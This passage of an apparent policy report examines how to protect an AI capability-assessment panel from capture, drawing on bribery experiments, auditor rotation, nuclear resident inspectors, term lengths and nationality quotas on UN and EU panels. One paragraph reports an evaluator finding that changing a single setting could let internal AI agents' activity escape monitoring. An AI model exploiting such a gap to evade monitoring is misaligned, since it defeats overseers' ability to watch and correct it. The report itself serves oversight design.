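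The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 talers, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3. An official who had already taken the bribe therefore lost 6 talers by favouring the firm, and had a selfish reason to do so only if it might bring another bribe later. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

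When the same pairs played together throughout, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers a round and officials chose the harmful option 43.3% of the time. When the pairs changed at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and harmful choices fell to 14.3%. Officials received fewer and smaller offers, and they also became less likely to return a favour.

Later experiments confirm rotation's effect on officials more clearly than its effect on those who bribe them. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning bribes. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often to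 strangers, and German firms responded with fewer and smaller bribes.

Abbink's result may not carry over well to AI, because his players could not recognise one another. He matched each firm with only three officials but did not tell the players this, so they could not tell when they had met before. Staff at the few frontier labs and the people who can assess them know each other by name. An assessor who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may be back at Anthropic two years later, and its managers will remember their earlier dealings, so rotation would interrupt the relationship but might not end it.

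Rotation also does little when every replacement faces the same incentives, as the three-year limit on Gujarat's pollution auditors showed.

### Rotation among auditors

Financial auditing provides evidence on how rotation works in practice. The partner who leads a company's audit must hand over to a colleague, usually within the same firm, after a fixed period. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors get a company to make to its draft accounts. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and in the old partner's last year, probably because the partner knew that a successor would soon go through the same accounts.

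If that explanation is right, an AI assessment body could get part of rotation's benefit without moving anyone, by telling assessors from the start that a colleague will review their work.

American results are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. Their sample included 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign of a benefit from bringing in a new one. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* also found no material improvement. It found limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain a serious misstatement after a change of partner, particularly when the audit firm was fairly new to the company.

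These studies cannot show whether limits are useful, because American lead partners already have to rotate at least every five years. If familiarity causes harm in the eighth or tenth year, the studies would include few such cases. The results do suggest that a body gains little by making a five-year limit much shorter.

A stricter rule would replace the whole audit firm. Lennox, in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, quotes the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending and programmes for the US Congress, as concluding that this might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the expense and the knowledge lost. The AI equivalent would bar an evaluator such as METR from assessing a lab after a few years, which could leave no qualified replacement because there are so few such organisations. Rotating individual evaluators is more practical and weakens personal friendships,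 but it leaves the organisation just as dependent on the lab for access.

### Inspectors who live beside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. These inspectors, who usually live near the plant, are the nearest older equivalent to evaluators embedded in an AI lab. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), they can stay at one plant for at most seven years. The agency also discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees.

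The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets no maximum for an inspector's total service or for the number of plants where they work, provided their performance is acceptable. The agency can therefore move an inspector away from a plant without losing their expertise. Inspectors also spend at least a week a year at another site, which they can compare with their own plant.

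The reasons for the seven-year limit are partly financial. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, explains that the limit was originally three years, to keep inspectors objective. The NRC raised it to five in 1981, when inflation and high mortgage rates made moving expensive and many inspectors were leaving. In 1997 it planned a trial of a seven-year limit, after a budget proposal to save $1.75 million by suspending the five-year limit for two years.

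When the GAO published *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* in 1983, the NRC had not yet forced any resident inspector to relocate under the rule, because it feared that many would resign. The report put the average personal cost of a move at $7,700. The GAO thought there were better ways to keep inspectors objective.

Callan, then the NRC's senior manager, believed that the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective and had brought "a fresh 'set of eyes'" to each plant, but he gave no measurements. In November 1997, ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1, so few can have been close to the limit. More than a fifth of inspectors had left the programme in the previous fiscal year, twice the rate of three years earlier. Seven years is best understood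 as a compromise between independence, experience and cost, not as the point at which inspectors become unreliable.

### What each departure costs

Knowledge of a particular lab can help an evaluator find flaws. During a three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026, a METR evaluator found that changing a single setting could let the activity of internal AI agents escape monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. However, the evaluator acquired that knowledge during the visit, so learning a lab's systems need not take years.

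New assessors who don't yet know where to look will depend more on the lab's briefings, as the regulator in Agrell and Gautier's model relied on the firm's measurements. Frequent rotation could therefore replace one form of influence with another. If an assessor needs six months to learn a lab's systems, a one-year posting leaves half the time for fully independent work, while a three-year posting leaves five-sixths.

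An overlap between outgoing and incoming assessors helps. The NRC (2026) allows about three months at some of its sites for an outgoing inspector to hand over to the new one. Gipper and colleagues found that American audit firms do something similar by having the next partner shadow the current one. But a successor who learns from the incumbent may also pick up the incumbent's assumptions, which may be one reason the American studies found so little benefit from bringing in a new partner. A new assessor could examine some of the evidence alone before discussing it with the outgoing one.

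Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work inside the lab could periodically review the evaluators' findings. This preserves continuity and gives someone less close to the lab a chance to object.

Shorter service also produces more former members. A panel of 40 with single three-year terms would lose 13 or 14 people a year, compared with six or seven if terms lasted six years. Some would want to work at a lab, and a member who knows renewal is impossible may start thinking about the next job well before leaving. Non-renewable terms therefore make cooling-off periods more important.

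### Terms for models that change within months

If a lab released a new frontier model every four months, a member with a three-year term would see nine of them. Members who keep working in the field can keep up with these releases, so terms need not be cut to a year or so to keep their technical knowledge current. Short terms would not solve the problem for members who have stopped working in the field, since their knowledge may already be out of date when they are appointed. Experience of how labs present evidence, and of which earlier assurances turned out to be wrong, also becomes more useful with time.

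Very short terms would also give labs a reason to delay. A lab that expected an adverse finding from the current panel could dispute every request for information until new members arrived. A panel that judges individual models should let departing members finish any assessment they have begun, but set a deadline so that they cannot stay indefinitely.

It would make sense to set different periods for different jobs. Specialists in a new kind of test could join for a single assessment. The person leading the work on one lab's models could switch to another lab's models after a year or two, overlapping briefly with their successor. Members who weigh the evidence and vote could serve a single term of about four years, with a quarter of the seats changing each year.

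With staggered four-year terms on a panel of 40, a coalition that controlled appointments for one year could fill ten seats. A finding with 28 supporters would keep 21, still a majority, if supporters and opponents left in proportion to their numbers. With three-year terms, it would fail. A finding supported by 24 members to 16 would fail with either term length. Longer terms would protect more findings, but they would keep a badly chosen or captured member on the panel longer, and few scientists would agree to six or eight years of unpaid work.

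## Geographic balance and limits by nationality

Staggered terms limit how many seats a coalition can fill in one year, but they do not stop one country's nationals from taking most of them. Rules on geographic balance try to prevent this by spreading seats among countries or regions. As a defence against capture, they rest on three premises:

- states have different interests in what a panel finds;
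- experts tend to share their own state's interests;
- members from different states do not line up behind one of them.

If all three are true, no single state's interest can prevail on a panel whose members come from many countries.

Two other reasons for balance do not depend on these premises. Governments may accept a finding more readily if people from countries like theirs helped to reach it, even if nationality made no difference to anyone's judgement. Members also bring knowledge of local conditions. Adan and colleagues report that when the international network of AI safety institutes tested AI agents in 2025, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A panel with no speakers of those languages might miss such a problem.

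Each reason for geographic balance calls for a different rule. Protection against capture requires members from both the states that would gain from a finding and those that would lose, while legitimacy requires treating states or regions fairly. Local knowledge depends more on where members have lived and worked than on their nationality. A limit by nationality therefore serves each purpose only roughly.

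### The UN and EU limits

The UN General Assembly resolution allows no more than two of the UN panel's 40 members to share a nationality or affiliation, so the panel needs at least 20 nationalities. IISD (2026), a research institute that covers UN negotiations, lists members from 37 countries, of which only China, Germany and the United States have two each.

One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, but a country's level of development has little to do with who gains from a finding about a frontier lab.

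Negotiators added the limits on nationality and affiliation to the UN General Assembly resolution separately during the 2025 negotiations. An early draft called for geographic balance but set no numerical limit. The next draft allowed at most two members of the same nationality and did not mention affiliation. In the draft after that, negotiators replaced the nationality limit with a limit of two members per affiliation and removed an instruction to give due consideration to governments' nominations. The final resolution restored that instruction and included both limits.

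One company with staff from 20 countries could have held all 40 seats under the nationality limit alone. If only the affiliation limit had applied, all 40 members could have been American, as long as they came from at least 20 organisations. The general call for geographic balance would have discouraged such extremes, but it set no fixed limit.

The drafts do not show who asked for each change, but Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, quotes Iran's position that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" and reports that others quietly agreed.

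Rahimi-Midani also fears that the final rule could exclude excellent candidates who have two nationalities or several institutional ties, while powerful states could still influence appointments quietly. The resolution does not explain how to count such people. For example, one member works for both Salesforce and Stanford, and might count towards the limit for either organisation or for both. The resolution also does not define an affiliation, so a company and its subsidiary might count as two organisations and hold four seats between them.

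The EU sets more detailed quotas. The European Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the EU's partners in the European Economic Area (EEA). It can make exceptions if a country has no qualified applicant or the panel would otherwise lack expertise in an important field. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from these 30 countries, so a panel of 60 can have at most 12 from elsewhere. Appointing one expert per country fills half of such a panel before the Commission compares applicants from different countries.

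The limit of three members per country applies only to EU and EEA countries. In principle, all 12 outside seats could go to Americans, four times as many as Germany or France could have. An alert about a model takes 31 votes, so 12 members could not issue one alone. But if all 12 opposed an alert, its supporters would need 31 of the other 48 votes, or 65%.

These quotas distribute seats fairly within Europe, but they do not balance the interests affected by a finding about an American or Chinese lab. Most EU and EEA countries have similar interests regarding such a lab, so adding an expert from another European country provides little protection against capture.

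### Nationality as a guide to interests

Skating judges and judges at the International Court of Justice tend to favour their own countries, which supports the premise that experts share their state's interests. A nationality limit works well against this bias. In the earlier example, a panel of 40 would find by 24 votes to 16 that a model had crossed a threshold. If the lab were American and both American members switched sides to protect it, the finding would still pass by 22 to 18.

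Most members of an AI panel will never have to judge a leading lab from their own country, because nearly all such labs are American or Chinese. Their states still have interests, but these are harder to predict from location. A country whose hospitals run on an American model could be harmed by a halt, while a neighbour that hopes to build its own models could gain time. States also want different things from a panel's general work. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

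Nationality is a better guide when governments choose their own officials, as some did for the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. But some members of the UN panel work outside their home countries. The member from Burkina Faso is a professor at the University of Luxembourg who also coordinates a research centre in Burkina Faso, according to AI4D, a network that supports African AI research. This person may understand both places well, but a table of nationalities shows only Burkina Faso.

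The clearest weakness of a nationality limit is that it does not restrict how many members work for companies from one country. Four of the UN panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies, but the panel has only two American members, so at least two of the four must be nationals of other countries. A lab with an international staff could even benefit from the limit by encouraging employees from countries with few AI specialists to apply for seats that Americans cannot fill.

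The affiliation limit closes part of this gap by allowing each company at most two seats. It does not limit the industry's total, so 11 companies could together hold the 21 seats needed for a majority. It may also not cover consultants, shareholders and academics whose research depends on a lab's money. The limit applies equally to all employers, so a large university with no stake in a finding cannot have a third professor on the panel.

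### Blocs and pressure on smaller states

Under the UN's limit, 11 countries with two members each could supply a majority. With the present membership, a majority would have to include people from at least 18 countries. An interested state would struggle to influence that many experts one at a time, but governments often act together.

The United Nations reports that the representative of Cyprus spoke for the EU's members and 15 other states at the session that appointed the panel. Nationals of those countries hold 14 of the 40 seats. The statement called on the panel's members to protect its independence, so it was hardly an attempt at capture. But if a group this large did have a common interest, a limit of two members per country would do little to restrain it, since the EU's 27 countries alone could legally fill every seat.

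Geographic balance may also make some votes easier to capture. An interested party will approach the members who are most open to influence, and a panel drawn from many countries will include some whose governments depend on a powerful state for trade, aid or computing power. That state could press the government, which could then press its expert. But each additional government that learns of the plan might expose it. There is no public evidence that any state has tried this with the UN panel.

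### Endosulfan and the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, has had a geographically balanced expert committee for two decades. The committee judges whether a chemical meets the criteria for international control, and the treaty's member states then decide whether to ban or restrict it. The committee's findings are therefore fairly similar to an AI capability finding that could lead to a halt.

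Governments designate the 31 experts on the Stockholm Convention's Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC). The convention's *POPRC Members* lists eight seats each for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific, seven for western European and other states, five for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for central and eastern Europe.

The European Community proposed a ban on endosulfan, an insecticide used on cotton and many other crops. India was its largest producer. The committee first had to decide whether endosulfan persisted in the environment, built up in living things, travelled long distances and caused harm.

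IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 October 2008* (2008) describes the first confrontation over endosulfan. The members from India and China objected to considering the proposal and lost by 24 votes to 2, with two abstentions. After a week of talks, members had not agreed on any of the criteria. The treaty allows the committee to decide by a two-thirds majority once it has exhausted efforts at consensus, and most members wanted to vote. Twenty-one voted that endosulfan met the criteria and three abstained, while the members from India and China refused to take part. The 21 came from all five regions, with six from India's own region and only four from the western group.

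During the debate, India's member insisted that he was not an interested party because he represented the environment ministry, not the industry ministry. He evidently thought he spoke for his government. A UN legal adviser later told the committee that its members were accountable to the conference of all the treaty's states, not to their own governments.

The pattern continued for two more years. In 2009, India's member walked out of a drafting group, and the others wrote up his position as one of two options (IISD, *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC*, 2009). The committee then voted 22 to 1, with three abstentions, that endosulfan was harmful enough to warrant global action. In 2010, it recommended a ban with exemptions by 24 votes to none, with five abstentions (IISD, *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010*, 2010).

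The states made the final decision at a conference in April 2011. India was seeking a common Asia-Pacific position against the ban, The Hindu reported, while an observer at the conference said African and Latin American states were leaning towards a ban. According to IISD's *Summary report, 25–29 April 2011* (2011), the states had never agreed on a rule for settling matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, and they failed to do so again that week. India therefore had more power at the conference than on the committee.

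The conference agreed to the ban, with exemptions that allowed specific uses to continue for about six years. The Hindu reported that India agreed once the others had addressed its concerns about exemptions and financial help. PANNA, a North American group that campaigns against pesticides, called the exemptions an unfortunate compromise that was necessary to get India to agree.

This is good evidence that spreading seats can contain one determined state. India had a large stake but only one of the committee's 31 seats, and it could not win the support of its own region and lost every important vote. Geographic balance also improved the discussion. The member from Sierra Leone shared some of India's doubts about the evidence and pointed out that little of it showed how long endosulfan lasted in hot climates.

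But India lost because the others were willing to outvote it. If a balanced committee will not outvote anyone, any member's government may be able to block a decision. In March 2009, an expert committee of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, also considered endosulfan. Down To Earth's *India scuttles curb on endosulfan* (2009) reported that 28 of the 29 members favoured listing it, but India's opposition alone blocked the listing. In 2013, India's member of the Stockholm committee blocked the first step towards controlling another pesticide, dicofol, according to a campaigner quoted in AgroPages' *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol* (2013).

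A two-thirds rule also makes it easier for a bloc to defeat a proposal. If all 31 members of the Stockholm committee vote, 11 can defeat a proposal, so the eight from Asia and the Pacific would have needed only three allies. They did not vote together on endosulfan, perhaps because few of their countries had much to lose from a ban. About 60 countries had banned it by 2009. A halt to a widely used AI model could affect far more states, so a lab's home government might find allies more easily than India did.

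The committee's timetable would also be too slow for AI. It took up endosulfan in October 2008 and considered one stage of the case each year, so the states could not agree on a ban until two and a half years later. Several new generations of a frontier model could appear in that time.

### Where the experts are

Geographic quotas are easier to fill in a field with researchers all over the world. The IPCC announced in 2018 that it had chosen 721 experts from 90 countries to write and edit its sixth assessment of climate research. Of these, 44% came from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly formerly communist states). These countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so even the IPCC's selection was far from proportional to population.

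Expertise in testing frontier models is more concentrated. Adan and colleagues examined what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in its three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Neither Canada nor Kenya, the network's only African member, has a documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

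African researchers also lack equipment. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Five of the African projects they studied used benchmarks to measure models' capabilities. None of the five documented access to a company's model before release or to the internal workings of a proprietary model. Someone judging a halt trigger would need this kind of access.

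A selector filling a seat from a country with few frontier specialists can choose a resident with little experience of capability tests or a national who works abroad. The resident may have to rely on colleagues or on a lab's own account of its model. The national working abroad may depend on a foreign university or company whose interests the quota was meant to balance. Either could be an excellent member, but the quota cannot guarantee independence, even if it seems to.

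### Training, pay and balance by interest

Training can widen the field of candidates. The Stockholm committee's secretariat held workshops in Africa, Asia and Latin America and published a handbook for members, who found both useful, according to IISD. It is less clear how much either improved the committee's decisions. In 2010, Germany's member noted that donor countries wanted evaluations of the workshops' effectiveness.

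AI evaluators would need more than workshops. Adan and colleagues recommend that every institute in a joint exercise get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. They also call for multi-year funding and dedicated computing power in Africa. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. If most new assessors trained at one lab or one government's institute, they might adopt its outlook, and even a panel with members from 37 countries could largely share it.

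Pay affects who can take a full part once appointed. The UN resolution encourages donors to cover travel for participants from developing countries, but this does not replace income lost from other work. Members with wealthy employers can spend weeks on drafts, while others may manage only the meetings, so a few people from rich countries can end up writing the report even when the panel's membership is balanced. The EU reimburses travel for all its experts and also pays some of them fees.

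A UN panel that paid each of its 40 members $500 a day for 40 days' work would spend $800,000 a year. This would be small compared with the cost of testing frontier models, and it would make members less dependent on an employer or government to subsidise their time. The money would have to come from a pooled fund. Otherwise, a donor could gain influence by paying for members from countries it wanted to win over.

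Balancing members by interest would address capture more directly than geographic balance. Before judging a model, a panel could list the states and labs that stood to gain or lose, then check its members' nationalities, employers and funding against that list. It could treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one affiliation, and cap the number of members with ties to any lab. For a finding about an American model, it could choose a rapporteur from neither the United States nor China. If the current UN panel also barred nationals of both countries from voting, it would lose four voters and need 19 of the remaining 36 for a majority.

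That last step seems too strict for most findings. It would exclude people because of their nationality, including some of the people best able to spot a weak test, and both governments would probably object. Limiting who drafts the finding would lose less expertise and still keep the two states with the most at stake from holding the most influential job.

Balancing a panel by interests would also require someone to decide which interests count. A lab could claim that a critic's research grant came from a rival's investor, or a state could claim that its ally was neutral. Nationality is a crude measure, but it is easy to check and hard to dispute. A panel could therefore limit its general membership by country and check for a balance of interests each time it assigned members to assess a particular model.
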